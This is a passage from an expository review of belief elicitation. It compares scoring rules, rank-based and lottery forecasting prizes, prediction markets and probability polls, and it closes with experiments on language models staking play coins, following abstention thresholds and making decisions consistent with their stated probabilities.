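Rewards may still be useful. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proper rules did better than improper ones, and improper ones did better than no reward. Healy and Kagel note that unrewarded answers are noisier and more often land on defaults such as 50%. But Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) conclude from a survey of experiments that complex methods do not systematically outperform unpaid questions.

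Players may also focus less on payment formulas than theorists do. Healy and Kagel paid 60 students by a linear rule, under which someone who thinks red is 60% likely would earn most on average by reporting 100%. Ninety percent of the students still reported 60%. Healy and Kagel recommend rewarding players, telling them that honest answers maximise their earnings, and putting the details in the instructions rather than on the answer screen. Danz and colleagues' description of the random numbers is a similar compromise, and they found that it did little harm.

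### Prizes for first place

Most forecasting contests rank players by score and reward only the top few, so players try to outrank each other rather than maximize their expected scores. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters, one who thinks an event is 80% likely and another who thinks it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the 80% forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she expects one time in five. If she instead reports 95%, she wins whenever it happens, which she expects four times in five. They credit Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) with the general analysis, a model in which two forecasters who care about their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

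The best size and direction for a misstatement depend on the standings. Suppose Ana trails Ben by 0.05 points on the quadratic score, and the last question is whether next month will have 5 to 14 rainy days. Both think this is 70% likely, and she expects Ben to say so. If she says 70% too, she is certain to finish second. If she says anything above 80%, she has a 70% chance of overtaking him, since she will if the event happens.

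Now suppose she trails by 0.10 points. Ben's penalty will be only 0.09 if the event happens, so she cannot catch him in that case even with a perfect forecast. She can finish first only if she reports less than 62% and the event doesn't happen, which has a 30% chance. Ben, by contrast, wants to match Ana's forecast, whatever it is, so that his lead cannot change.

MacKay was once in Ben's position. He led the 2010 York tournament with a few matches to go, and his head of department was second. To protect his lead, MacKay gave more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, and then realised that they nearly matched the bookmakers'. The head of department turned out to have been submitting probabilities from bookmakers' odds.

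Players have gamed the scoring more deliberately on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Andrew Landgraf won its 2017 contest to forecast the American college basketball tournament. By his own account, he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this harms organisers in two ways, because players submit forecasts they don't believe and spend effort anticipating each other that could have gone into the forecast.

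Prizes based on rank encourage players to misstate their beliefs in every format, whether they bet or report probabilities directly. In a contest to pick winners against the spread, a player who is one game behind with one game left must pick the opposite team from the leader to have any chance of catching up, whatever she believes. Prizes that grow faster than the score cause a milder version of the same problem. With Metaculus's squared totals, an even chance of 0 or 200 points is worth about twice as much as a certain 100. MacKay advises making a forecaster's bonus proportional to her score and never triggering it at a threshold.

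Exaggeration may not always hurt the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues mention a model in which a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They add that better ways of combining forecasts beat simple averaging in practice and can make use of honest reports.

### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give players a strict incentive to be honest if the forecasts and outcomes alone fix the winner. Their solution is to draw the winner at random, with better scores giving better chances. With *n* players and a proper score between 0 and 1, each player's chance of the prize is

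1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning the prize, and the scores raise or lower that chance. Honest reporting is best for Ana for the same reason as in the pool that pays players for beating the average score. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, as in binarized scoring, because she either gets the prize or doesn't.

The lottery's drawback is that it favours good forecasters only weakly. Suppose the true probability is 80% and the same two players are at 80% and 90%. The player at 80% has a 48.5% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 58.5% chance if it doesn't, so she wins 50.5% of the time on average. Yet Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two players and one event, no contest that rewards honest reporting selects the more accurate player more often than this lottery does, under mild technical conditions.

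With many events, the organizer can run one lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The better forecaster's chance of the prize then approaches certainty as events are added, provided that players treat the events as unrelated, but it does so slowly. If each of the two players kept the same probabilities throughout, the better one would need about 27,000 questions for a 95% chance of winning. Ranking the players by total score would take about 170 questions if both forecast honestly, but it would give them a reason to misstate their beliefs. Paying everyone in proportion to their score avoids the lottery, but gives up the publicity of a single large prize, such as the $1,000,000 that Netflix offered for predicting film ratings.

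### Copying, and sealed entries

Late entrants can copy earlier answers, which pulls forecasts towards the crowd. A copied forecast may be sincere, since a player can reasonably trust the crowd more than herself, but it makes the organiser count one person's information twice. Probabilities on a public page are the easiest thing to copy, so copying affects direct reports at least as much as bets. Healy cites a theoretical result that bets in a parimutuel pool can reveal all the players' information in equilibrium if everyone bets at once, but not if they bet in turn.

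Sealed, simultaneous entries stop players from copying each other. MacKay concludes from his own tournament that players should submit all their forecasts in advance, so that they can't adjust to the standings either. This makes forecasting more laborious and the forecasts less current. Before a World Cup with 32 teams, players would have to consider 496 possible pairings to forecast 64 matches, and they couldn't account for an injury in the second week. Collecting sealed entries just before each match would keep the forecasts current and prevent copying, but players would know the standings again. Sealing entries also doesn't stop players like Landgraf, who guess what others will submit.

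### Players with something else at stake

The café owner who dreads a wet month has a reason to misreport even when she plays alone. Suppose she shares Ana's beliefs, but a dollar is worth twice as much to her if there are 15 or more rainy days. She again does best by dividing her 100 credits in proportion to her probability for each range times the value of a dollar in that range. That gives 8, 33, 25 and 33 credits, so she appears to think a very wet month is as likely as one with 5-9 rainy days.

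The same distortion arises under every proper rule when the stakes are small. Paying in chances of a prize does not remove it, because the prize is also worth more to her in a wet month. Her spread bets and rewarded probabilities are distorted in the same direction, while an unrewarded probability pays nothing she could use as insurance. An organiser who knew the factor of two could recover her beliefs by halving her last stake and rescaling, but he will rarely know it. Excluding people with an interest in the outcome is simpler, but it would exclude the café owner, who may well follow the weather more closely than anyone else.

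Players may also misstate a belief to hedge a bet they have already made. If Ana has bet on 15 or more days and the organiser then pays her for stating the probability of that outcome, she has a reason, if she is cautious, to state a lower probability than she believes. Paying for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random, prevents this, as it did with the nine bookmakers, but halves the expected reward for each. The problem seems modest in practice. Healy's survey of experiments lists one study that found no hedging between tasks and another that found very little, though *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) cites evidence that people do hedge in some problems.

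### Rewarding confidence without changing the pick

Pęski and Stewart study a related problem that random payment does not solve. Organisers often ask for a decision and then for the player's confidence in it. Suppose Ana wins 10 credits if she picks the right range, and then earns a quadratic score, worth up to 30 credits, for stating the probability that her pick is right. If she picks 5-9 days, which she thinks is 40% likely, and says so, she expects 4 + 22.8 = 26.8 credits. If she picks 0-4 days, which she thinks is 10% likely, and says so, she expects 1 + 27.3 = 28.3. The second pick earns more because the bonus rewards certainty, and she is surer that 0-4 days is wrong than that 5-9 days is right. She therefore gains by picking the range she thinks least likely, even though she states her confidence honestly.

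Keeping the bonus no larger than the prize prevents this, but it makes the reward for stating confidence accurately weak. Karni's method, in which the computer compares the stated probability with a random number, needs no such limit. If Ana's probability of being right is *q*, her chance of winning the bonus is (1 + *q*²)/2, which always rises with *q*. Her chance is 58% if she picks 5-9 days and 50.5% if she picks 0-4, so the best pick for the prize is also the best for the bonus.

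Whether an organiser can reward a player for stating her beliefs truthfully without affecting her choice depends on the question. Pęski and Stewart prove that this is always possible when the question is how much she expects to earn from her choice, or how much she expects to lose compared with the best choice in hindsight. These two amounts add up to what she expects the best choice would earn, which her own choice doesn't affect, so the choice that maximises one minimises the other. Asking how likely her choice is to be the best one is also safe when she simply wins or loses, as in Ana's case. But in many games with graded payoffs, any reward that makes her answer that question truthfully can also change her choice.

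Asking players about their total score can also distort their answers. Suppose a test pays for each correct answer, and the organiser also rewards players for accurately stating the chance that they got at least one right. In Pęski and Stewart's simple example, the test repeats one question four times, with the same four possible answers. A player who is unsure can give a different answer each time, which guarantees exactly one correct answer and lets her truthfully report 100%. But she would maximise her expected test score by giving her likeliest answer all four times. Asking for her expected score instead would cause no conflict.

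The difficulty arises only because the organiser asks for a single number that depends on the player's choice. If Ana instead states probabilities for all four ranges, a proper scoring rule can reward the whole forecast regardless of her pick. That is practical for four ranges of rainy days but much less so for dozens of outcomes.

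## How betting games compare with direct probability questions in experiments

An organiser who wants Ana's forecast could ask her directly for four percentages, with no reward for accuracy. Grapow's method requires dozens of betting choices to get the same forecast, so it has to produce better answers to be worth her time.

Experimenters have compared rewarded answers with unrewarded ones since at least 2001. Most reward a stated probability with either the quadratic score or Karni's random-number method, and so turn it into a bet. Far fewer have compared simple bets with a plain probability question.

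### Rewarded and unrewarded answers

In their survey, Charness and colleagues found only two studies with credible statistics in which a complicated reward did better than a plain question, and they have doubts about both.

Wang reused the task from her experiment with Palfrey, in which participants forecast other people's choices in a two-player game. Forecasts rewarded under the quadratic score were further from 50% than unrewarded ones. Only the rewarded forecasts predicted the players' choices better than random guessing, and their correlation with those choices was just 0.077. Charness and colleagues add that unrewarded people who stayed near 50% may have been unsure, which would be reasonable in a game this hard to predict.

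Massoni and co-authors had people judge 100 times which of two circles contained more dots, and say how confident they were. They adjusted the difficulty to each person, so they could calculate how confident that person ought to have been. Answers under Karni's method came closer to this standard than unrewarded answers, partly because some unrewarded people left their confidence at the default of 75%. But answers under the quadratic score were worse than unrewarded ones on almost every measure. They clustered at 50% and 100%, and caution could explain only the cluster at 50%. The long session may also have favoured Karni's method, since it gave people time to learn the rule and gave those without a reward time to get bored.

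Other experiments found little difference. Sonnemans and Offerman asked people what share of a hidden wheel of fortune was blue. Players could spin the wheel up to 20 times before guessing, so the number of spins measured their effort. Average guesses were almost identical with the quadratic score and with no reward, and rewarded players did not spin more often.

Burfurd and Wilkening told people the mix of black and white balls in two buckets, drew balls from one of them, and asked how likely it was that the balls came from bucket A. Karni's method and the plain question were about equally accurate overall. Karni's method did better among people with strong statistical reasoning. The plain question did better when the draws carried no information and people only had to repeat the 50% they had been told, especially among weaker reasoners. Similarly, Danz and colleagues found that showing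 Pittsburgh students the payoffs led them away from a number on their screens. Rewards seem to help when people have to work out the answer, but can get in the way when they already know it.

Plain questions had a weakness here too. Strong reasoners were more likely to answer 0%, 50% or 100% when nobody paid them for accuracy.

In online experiments, Burdea and a co-author found that less-educated participants were more accurate with complex rewards, whereas in the bucket experiment the stronger reasoners gained. The two researchers suggest that the quality of online answers depends less on whether a rule makes honesty the best strategy than on whether people understand the task and put effort into it. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a later comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that binarized scoring and a method like Karni's, despite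 their theoretical advantages, did not always produce better data than unrewarded questions.

Charness and colleagues therefore prefer the plain question for most experiments, since it is cheaper, faster and easier to understand. They conjecture that simple rewards, such as a fixed prize for guessing a count exactly, would do better than either the plain question or betting games, but hardly anyone has tested this.

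### When the payout rule hardly matters

In Palfrey and Wang's experiment, the linear rule pushed many forecasts to the extremes. Andersen and his co-authors got a different result in an experiment a week before the 2008 American presidential election. They asked people for their beliefs on three questions about the election and one about how men and women would do on a test of empathy, and paid them by either the linear rule or the quadratic score. On three of the four questions, they found no detectable difference between the answers under the two rules, and people paid by the linear rule were no more likely to give extreme answers.

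These participants may have answered the question without working out which answer paid best, as most of Healy and Kagel's students did under the linear rule. Palfrey and Wang's students made many forecasts on the same kind of question, which gave them more chance to notice that extreme forecasts paid more. A linear rule could therefore work in a one-off game but fail in a season-long one. Neither experiment tested that directly, though, and Charness and colleagues point out that Andersen's team did not measure whether the answers under either rule were accurate.

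### Predicting what people do

Another way to compare methods is to see whether people act on the beliefs they report. Trautmann and van de Kuilen did this with the take-it-or-leave-it ultimatum game. Proposers stated how likely the responder was to accept each of six possible offers, and responders stated how likely each offer was. Some people answered without a reward, some under the quadratic score, and some by choosing between a bet on the event and a sure sum.

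The researchers also asked for the chance that each event would not happen. The two answers should add up to 100%, and unrewarded answers came closer to doing so. Rewarded answers were better at predicting which offer a proposer would make, but they were right only about 30% of the time, compared with 17% for a random guess among the six offers. Average beliefs were very similar under all the methods, with no significant difference in accuracy. The plain question is therefore the better choice for getting coherent percentages, though there is a modest reason to use a reward when the aim is to predict behaviour.

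In other experiments that rewarded people for accurate forecasts of their opponent, they typically chose the action that paid best under their own stated forecast 60% to 80% of the time. Some of those games had three actions, and in those, choosing at random would have picked the best-paying action a third of the time.

Not all of the remaining mismatches come from bad measurement. Charness and colleagues describe someone who knows a die is loaded and would say so, but bets as if it were fair because the arithmetic is easier. Her stated belief is accurate, but an observer who inferred her belief from her bet would get it wrong.

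Asking people for forecasts can also change the behaviour the forecasts are meant to explain. Croson found that people contributed less to a shared fund after she paid them to forecast others' contributions. Gächter and Renner found that people contributed more, and Wilcox and Feltovich found no difference. Charness and colleagues consider the question unsettled and advise researchers to ask first for whatever matters most to the study.

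### Drawing a forecast instead of describing it

How a question is presented may matter more than the reward. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, recruited 619 adults online for a flat payment and showed each one 100 numbers between 1 and 10, one every 0.6 seconds. The numbers came from one of six distributions. In one distribution, 66 of the 100 numbers were 2, 3 or 4. Participants then predicted what another 100 draws from the same distribution would look like.

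One group built a histogram by placing 100 markers on the numbers from 1 to 10. The others answered direct questions about the next 100 draws, such as what the median and the extreme values would be. The same statistics calculated from the histograms were substantially more accurate than the direct answers on all ten measures, for both individuals and group averages. The advantage remained after the researchers cleaned up the direct answers as favourably as they could.

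Placing 100 markers is a credit allocation in which the credits are worth nothing. People who give poor answers about medians and ranges may therefore have a good sense of the whole distribution, and a game could be accurate because of its display, not its stakes. The direct questions were about statistics such as medians, so the experiment doesn't measure how much better the histogram is than asking for a percentage for each number. The task also suited the display, since people had just seen 100 numbers and had to reproduce roughly how often each occurred, whereas Ana has no such sample of next month's weather.

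In a related comparison, Rothschild, Goldstein and Teschner's *A Competition Among New Methods For Eliciting Probability Distributions* tested seven graphical interfaces against the traditional method. Even the most complicated interfaces took people less time and gave more accurate results.

Rothschild (2012), in *Expectations*, built a tool for eliciting beliefs about real-world quantities such as petrol prices, film receipts and the unemployment rate. A person gives a best estimate, then spreads 100 chances among nine ranges that the tool centres on it. If she puts more than 50 in one range, the tool splits that range into smaller ones. Because the ranges are based on her own estimate, the organiser's choice of thresholds cannot influence her answer.

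In the first study, 120 people used the tool. Another 129 rated their confidence on a four-point scale and gave a lower limit they were 90% sure the answer was above and an upper limit they were 90% sure it was below. People with narrower distributions also had more accurate best estimates, both among people answering the same question and across one person's answers to different questions. The link was weaker or undetectable for the confidence ratings and the limits. Rothschild could therefore make a more accurate group forecast by giving more weight to people with narrow distributions. A betting market also gives surer traders more weight when they stake more, but his respondents staked nothing.

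Their distributions were still too narrow. On the calorie questions, the standard deviation of a person's own distribution was about 22% of its average, while different people's best estimates for the same food varied by 37%. If people had allowed for how wrong they could be, their own spreads should have been much closer to the spread of everyone's best estimates.

In a second study, Rothschild promised a bonus to the five people with the most accurate distributions and compared 99 people who could win it with 103 who could not. The bonus group took about a minute and a half longer, partly because their instructions were longer, but their distributions were almost equally wide (18% of the average on the calorie questions in both groups). This is weak evidence against rewards in general, because a bonus based on rank gives players no clear reason to be honest.

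### Crowding the middle

People can make poor forecasts with a good display, even when they know the right answer. In *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2020), 379 people in Jena bid in an auction against a computer. The researchers told them that the computer would pick its bid at random from a range, with every bid equally likely, and they had to pass a test on what that meant before they could start. Each person then divided 100 points among five equal parts of the range to say where the bid would fall. The correct division was 20 points on each part.

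The correct answer was an equal split of 20 for each of the five ranges, but more than 72% of people gave something else. In the main version, the average division was 12, 22, 30, 24 and 12, which gave too much to the middle range and far too little to the two outer ones. The pattern appeared in all seven versions of the experiment, and a bias towards equal shares cannot explain it.

People were paid according to a quadratic score, and the instructions told them that reporting their true beliefs would maximise their expected earnings. But the reward was small. If the score ran from 0 to a maximum of €4, giving the average division instead of the correct one would have reduced earnings by about 5 cents. In a contest with logarithmic scoring, the same division would lose about 0.10 bits per question against a baseline of equal chances, which is two thirds of what Ana expects to gain with her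 rainfall forecast.

Crosetto and his co-authors think the bias may be in people's beliefs rather than in how they report them. People's allocations correlated with their own bids in the auction, which would be expected if they really thought middling bids were more likely. In that case neither a bet nor a plain question would remove the bias. The experiment cannot settle this, because everyone reported beliefs in the same way and no group answered without a reward.

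In an experiment by Benjamin and colleagues, participants asked about 1,000 coin flips gave too much probability to the two outer ranges, rather than favouring the middle. Each outer range covered hundreds of possible counts of heads and each inner one only a few, so people may have been responding to the width of the ranges. An organiser who corrected for one of these biases could make the other worse.

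### Play money against real money

A group's forecast depends on both how people give their answers and how the organiser combines them. Betting markets combine answers through prices, and defenders of real-money markets have long argued that these prices are accurate only because traders can lose money.

In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls comparing a play-money market with a real-money one more than 20 years ago. He ran NewsFutures, a play-money market that gave small cash prizes to its best traders, and bet the economist Justin Wolfers that its forecasts would be no worse than those of TradeSports, then the largest real-money market operating in the United States. With the computer scientist David Pennock, they compared the two markets over an American football season of more than 200 games, and entered both in a contest with 1,947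 individual forecasters. Both markets were ahead of 84% of the forecasters from the first week. The play-money market finished the season sixth and the real-money market eighth.

The markets probably climbed in the rankings from the first week to the last because luck averaged out. After a few games, about 300 people had better scores than the markets, many of them by chance, and most fell back as the season went on.

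Servan-Schreiber concludes that "Money did not matter at all", but the result doesn't support so strong a claim. A gap of two places among nearly 2,000 entrants is negligible, but one season is too short to rule out a small difference. Traders on both markets could also look up bookmakers' odds, so the play-money traders may have relied on information from real-money betting, and the comparison cannot rule this out.

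He has more recent evidence from Hypermind, a play-money market he started in 2014, which pays out $5,000 a year in prizes. It has handled nearly a million trades on more than 1,000 questions, and events it priced at 80% happened close to 80% of the time. That shows good calibration, but a market can be well calibrated even if its prices give little information about which events will happen.

He also compared Hypermind's daily forecasts with those of two real-money markets, PredictIt and Betfair, on the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's nomination and election, and Emmanuel Macron's election. Hypermind was on average 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair. But the comparison covers only four events, chosen afterwards because they were surprising, so a market that gave outsiders slightly better chances would have come out ahead on all of them. Servan-Schreiber also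 earns his living from play-money forecasting.

His argument about influence is stronger than these figures. In a play-money market where everyone starts with the same bankroll, traders can move prices more than others only after being right more often, whereas in a real-money market they can do it by being rich. However, Rothschild describes the amount people are willing to gamble as a proxy for their confidence, and traders with nothing to lose have less reason to hold back when they are unsure. Which effect matters more probably depends on who trades. Enthusiasts who care about their ranking have most of the incentive that real money would provide.

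### Markets against polls that ask for probabilities

An organiser can also ask many people for probabilities and combine them without running a market. Rothschild cites an analysis by Pennock and Reeves of 2,231 players who stated probabilities for American football games. Only six players were more accurate than the simple average of all the players' probabilities, so the average ranked about as high as the two markets did in Servan-Schreiber's comparison.

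In the early 2010s, a four-year tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, provided a more direct test. Volunteers forecast world events. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported in 2017 on more than 2,400 of them, whom the organisers had randomly assigned to trade in a market, state probabilities individually, or state them in teams. Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams that stated probabilities beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then moved the average further from 50% to correct for excess caution.

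Markets beat a plain average because of how they combined people's information, and a few formulas for combining forecasts could close the gap. The comparison is not entirely even, because team members could discuss the questions while traders interacted only through prices.

In a study published in 2019, Jason Dana and colleagues removed the difference between the two crowds by having each trader state a probability before placing each trade. The stated probabilities, combined with similar formulas, were at least as accurate as the market's prices. Combining the stated probabilities with the prices was more accurate than using prices alone, which means that the traders knew things that their bets had not put into the price. The market may still have influenced their answers, since traders could see the current price before stating a probability. The markets in this tournament ran on play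 money, so neither study shows how a real-money market would have performed.

Servan-Schreiber attributes the success of these polls to the way organisers weighted people by their records, trained them in probability, put them in teams and rewarded them for being right over many questions. He reports that the best amateurs beat professional analysts with access to classified information by 30%. Organisers can use these methods with any format, although a market does the weighting automatically.

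### Language models that bet

Researchers have recently run these experiments with language models instead of human players. For *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) generated 100 mathematics and logic questions and had six models answer them. Three other models (Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) then forecast whether each of the six had answered each question correctly. The forecasters saw the question and a short description of each model, but not its name. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and after each round the forecasters learned which answers had been right.

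In half the runs, the forecasters only said "yes" or "no". In the other half, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 play coins on each forecast at even odds, starting with a million coins. Every forecaster did three runs of each kind, giving 5,400 forecasts with stakes and 5,400 without.

Forecasts with stakes were right 81.5% of the time and those without 79.1%, a gap that could be due to chance. The forecasters that bet improved more over the four rounds, from 75.3% to 87.2%, compared with 79.4% to 82.3% for the others. The size of the stakes was more informative.

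| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001-10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001-40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The six models answered 72.8% of the questions correctly overall, so a forecaster that always said "yes" would have been right almost as often as the smallest bets were. Four of the models answered at least 90% correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. A forecaster that said "yes" for the four strong models and "no" for the two weak ones would have been right 86.2% of the time, more often than either group was overall. Much of the improvement between rounds may therefore have come from working out which two models were weak.

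Part of the pattern in the table comes from growing bankrolls. In the first round, a forecaster with a million coins and 150 forecasts could stake an average of at most about 6,700 coins on each. By the start of the fourth round, the average bankroll was 4.3 million, enough for about 28,700 on each, and the forecasters had also become more accurate. Large stakes were therefore more common in later rounds, when forecasts were better anyway. Growing bankrolls cannot explain the whole pattern, because the largest bets were right more often than forecasts in any single round. Comparing stakes as shares of the bankroll would separate the effect of bankroll growth from any link between stake size and accuracy.

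Small stakes did not always mean low confidence either. In the first round of one run, Qwen bet one coin on each of the 150 forecasts. Those bets make up about a sixth of the bets in the lowest row.

An organiser could use these stakes to sort the models' forecasts from least to most reliable, but could not read a probability from them. At even odds, a player who wanted the highest average total would put 100,000 coins on each of the ten or so forecasts she was surest of and one coin on the rest. Stakes between those limits depend on caution and habit as well as belief. The experiment shows that stakes add information to a bare "yes" or "no", but Todasco did not ask any forecaster for a probability, so it did not test whether stakes are more informative than a stated percentage.

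### Whether models follow the rules of the bet

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, comes closer to that comparison, using small open models. Each question came with a scoring rule that let the model choose between a bet and a sure sum. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining to answer earned a stated amount, such as 0.75. At 0.75, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, and it should decline more often as the sure sum rises.

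Moon tested 12 versions of four model families and found that the wording of the offer affected how often they declined questions far more than the size of the sure sum did. With a sure sum of 0.75, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. They declined 91% when Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". Raising the sure sum from 0.5 to 0.9 should make declining more attractive, but it had almost no effect with that line, and without it the models declined slightly less often.

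The models did little better when Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or decline. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where a model that follows the rule scores 1 and one that ignores the sure sum scores 0.

He then decided for the models when to answer. He asked each one whether its own answer was correct, took the probability it gave to "correct", adjusted that figure using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold to the result. With a sure sum of 0.5, the models answered 46% of questions under this policy and got 71% of those right. At 0.75 they answered 17% and got 82% right, and at 0.9 they answered 4% and got 89% right. Models with the "I abstain" line answered between 7% and 9% of questions whatever the sum.

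For these models, asking for a belief and letting the organiser place the bet worked better than letting the model bet, at least at 0.5. At 0.75 the results were too close to tell which was better. A correction that Moon fitted on one set of trivia questions did worse than the "I abstain" line on another set. Larger models may respond differently. Moon cites a test in which four frontier models declined more often as the sure sum rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored less than they would have by declining everything.

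Adding stakes can also change the probability a model gives. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, took 200 cases from 20 public datasets and asked six small models for the probability of an event in each. They then presented each case again with losses attached and asked for a decision and a new probability. One case was a student who had failed every course so far. Unnecessary help carried a loss of 100 and a missed dropout a loss of 1,000, so the model should offer help if it puts the chance of dropping out above 100/1,100, or about 9%. The researchers described each decision in eight ways, one of them as a bet, without changing the threshold.

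The models often chose actions that contradicted the probabilities they had just stated, and those probabilities changed when costs were introduced, although the evidence was the same. Training the models on their own earlier probabilities, each paired with the decision that followed from it, made them substantially more consistent, including on subjects and descriptions absent from training. Yamin and his co-authors measured consistency, not accuracy, so a model could pass their test while giving inaccurate probabilities about the student.
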